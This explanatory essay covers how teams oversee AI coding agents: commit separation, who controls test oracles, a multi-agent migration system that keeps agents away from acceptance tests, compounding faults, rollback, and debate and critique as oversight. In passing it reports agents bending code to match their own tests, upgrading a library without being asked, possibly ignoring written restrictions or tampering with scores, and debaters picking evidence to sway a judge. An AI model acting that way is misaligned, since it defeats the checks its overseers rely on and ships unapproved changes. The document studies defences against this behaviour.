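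On 131 patches by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent, the tests loaded in every version in RucTangle's commit histories. For four other methods, between 20.6% and 37.4% of the histories contained at least one version whose tests failed to load. Tests that load may still fail when run. A commit that RucTangle groups as refactoring may also change behavior, so it still needs an equivalence check.

Separate commits also make faults easier to trace. Jiang and colleagues took 453 agent patches that caused regressions and asked two models to repair them. When the models had RucTangle's commit history and an automated search for the faulty commit, their first-attempt success rates rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one and from 30.8% to 36.0% for the other. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the separation alone. In one attempt, a misleading commit message led an agent to repeatedly reconsider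 a correct repair.

Some edits that look inseparable can be split by adding an intermediate version. If the shop wants to accept euros, the agent can first give every price a currency, with dollars as the only choice, and prove that the shop's behavior hasn't changed. It can then add euros in a much smaller commit. This takes extra work on a version nobody wants to release. If the edit can't be split this way, people have to review all of it as an intended change, and the proposal doesn't reduce their work on that part.

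### Who owns the oracle

Another objection is that agents often write both the code and its specification, so a single misunderstanding can affect both. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes an agent that reversed two arguments in an email command to match a test it had written, although this contradicted the published standard in its working folder.

For behavior that should stay the same, the old program removes much of this problem. The team still has to control the oracle, which includes the inputs and the comparison rules as well as the expected outputs. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* recommends recording separately who proposes an input, who determines the expected output and what validates that output. A team could divide the decisions like this:

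| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Adding a permitted input to the tests | Anyone, including the agent |
| Setting the output for unchanged behavior | The reference program, when someone runs it |
| Setting the output for new behavior | A person responsible for the product |
| Excluding inputs or ignoring part of the output | A person who approves the exception by name |
| Replacing the reference program | A person, after reviewing every accepted difference |

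An agent can safely add inputs because another comparison can only make the check stricter. Removing an input or ignoring an output can weaken the check, so someone other than the agent must make those decisions.

*CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a migration system built around this division. Eight specialized AI agents handle analysis, planning, translation, testing and optimization. Before the work begins, people choose an external test suite that no agent may write or modify. An agent that doesn't write code runs these tests, and the agent that writes the code sees only a report of the results. Ordinary software with fixed rules determines when the migration is finished. The translating agent also writes its own tests to find faults, but these don't count toward acceptance.

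The system divides a migration into milestones, each of which must pass the tests for all earlier milestones as well as its own. Afterward, another agent compares the old and new code part by part. If it finds something missing, the system adds a milestone and resumes work.

Habibi and colleagues tried CodeMeepo on nine programs. Its translations passed 1,334 of 1,348 tests, while those of ReCodeAgent, an earlier multi-agent system running on the same model, passed 1,129. The hardest program was a 15,554-line Python service that manages optical modules in network switches. CodeMeepo's Rust version passed all 105 tests, and ReCodeAgent's passed 53. The part-by-part comparison also found four behaviors that none of the tests covered, including the original's command-line options.

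As with Bun, the tests guided the repairs, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than one on held-out tests. The tests did not detect the four missing behaviors. An AI judge found them, and it may have overlooked others. Some of the restrictions on the agents are only written instructions, which an agent could ignore. Habibi and colleagues guarded the published scores against tampering by running a clean copy of the tests.

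### When agents wrote the reference program

A more serious objection concerns projects that agents change every day. If each version is the reference for the next, a difference that one check misses becomes part of the standard for all later checks. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of introducing an undetected difference, independently of the others. The chance of at least one after 200 changes is

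1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

| Chance per change | After 20 changes | After 200 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% |

Real changes depend on one another. In Multi-step SWE, agents carried 69 projects through 5 to 15 requests each, always building on their own earlier code. Across the nine models tested, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps and completed the whole project in 18.5% of its attempts. If its steps had been independent and equally hard, it would have completed only about 1% of eight-step projects.

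If faults cluster, the 87% would be lower because more projects would have no faults, but the projects with faults would tend to have more of them. With a 1% chance of a fault per change, the expected number of faulty changes after 200 would still be two.

Whether an agent or a human made a single earlier change seems to have a small effect on an agent's next task. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compares how often agents solved a second task after each kind of change. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate was 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points lower after an agent's change than after a human's, depending on the model. In one smaller set of 36 tasks, a model did slightly better after an agent's change.

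A team can limit the accumulation by keeping the last version people have good reason to trust and comparing new versions directly with it. Each later comparison is then another chance to catch a difference missed at change 57. Zeng and colleagues grade migrations this way, using hidden recordings of the original program's behavior and adjusting them only for documented changes. In one migration, an agent upgraded a library without being asked and changed how the application handled two web requests. In another attempt, an agent made the same upgrade, compared the result with the original application and reversed the upgrade.

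Sound proofs of full equivalence don't accumulate risk in the same way, because 200 equivalent steps still end in an equivalent program. The remaining risk comes mostly from errors that could affect many steps at once, such as a bug in the checker or a wrong assumption about the trusted reference. As intended changes accumulate, that reference covers less of the current program. People then have to approve a new one, and should do so deliberately instead of letting the latest version become the reference automatically.

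### Staged release and rollback

Some faults will still get past every check, so a team also needs a staged release and a way to restore the old version. This follows the suggestion in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to let an agent explore freely wherever people can recover from even its worst action. The paper's example is a small aircraft flying high enough that someone has time to rescue it.

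Suppose the shop's software handles ten million calls a day and the new version receives 1% of them. A fault that affects one call in a thousand will occur about 100 times on the first day. A fault that affects one in a million has only about a 10% chance of occurring that day, and someone still has to notice it. Staged release therefore limits the damage from common faults but does little to reveal rare ones. Malicious code could also be written to stay inactive until the release is complete.

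Rollback needs preparation. If the new version stores orders in a format that the old one can't read, rolling back could lose every order placed since the release. The team can keep the old format until it trusts the new version, and rehearse the rollback before any customer uses the new version. Keeping features and restructuring in separate commits also lets the team withdraw a faulty feature without undoing the restructuring.

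Restoring the old code does not undo everything the new code did. It can't retrieve leaked customer addresses, sent emails or shipped goods, and it can't recover deleted records without a backup. In AI development, a faulty data-processing program may also affect a model trained on its output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that such flaws are expensive to correct because developers have to retrain the model, and that developers may never detect them. Code that can cause these harms needs its strongest checks before it reaches the first user.

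### Debate and model-assisted critique

Equivalence checks can't show whether the 1,000 lines that change behavior on purpose are correct, because the old program doesn't define what the new behavior should be. Other forms of scalable oversight are meant for such cases.

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge (a person or a weaker model) chooses between them. In consultancy, a simpler alternative, one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often erred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A pull request in which an agent explains why its own change is correct resembles consultancy. A team could add a second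 agent that argues against the change and names an input that the changed code handles incorrectly. The reviewer could then run that input instead of deciding which agent is more persuasive.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank oversight methods for agents in production. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) says that even when a debate reaches the right verdict and every statement in it is accurate, a model can choose its evidence to influence what else the judge believes. A model can't influence a proof checker this way, but it can still influence the person who reads the theorem.

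Model-assisted critique has been used more in practice. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a model called CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did. People working with it wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary problems than the model alone. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later automated reviewer from OpenAI was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025.

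Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious faults with a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. This supports the idea that checking code can take less computation than writing it, but their test included only faults that people had already confirmed. When they reduced the reviewer's computation, its detection rate fell faster on model-written code than on human code. They warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

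Model-written reviews don't always help experts find serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which these reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and did not save them time.

### What the old program can't supply

Somebody who knows what the shop wants has to review the 1,000 lines of intended changes. Suppose these lines add discount codes. Reviewers can't tell from the old program whether a customer may combine two codes, or whether a code applies to items already on sale. They also can't tell from it whether the shop still wants to round 22.5 cents down, whether a new rule is legal or fair, or whether a future programmer will understand the source code.

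People often can't answer such questions in advance either. *The Verification Horizon* observes that they may be unable to state all their expectations until a counterexample shows what they left out. Comparing the new program with the old one can help by producing examples of what has changed. If the shop's owner sees that an order with two half-price codes now costs a quarter of the full price, they can say whether that is acceptable without reading any code.
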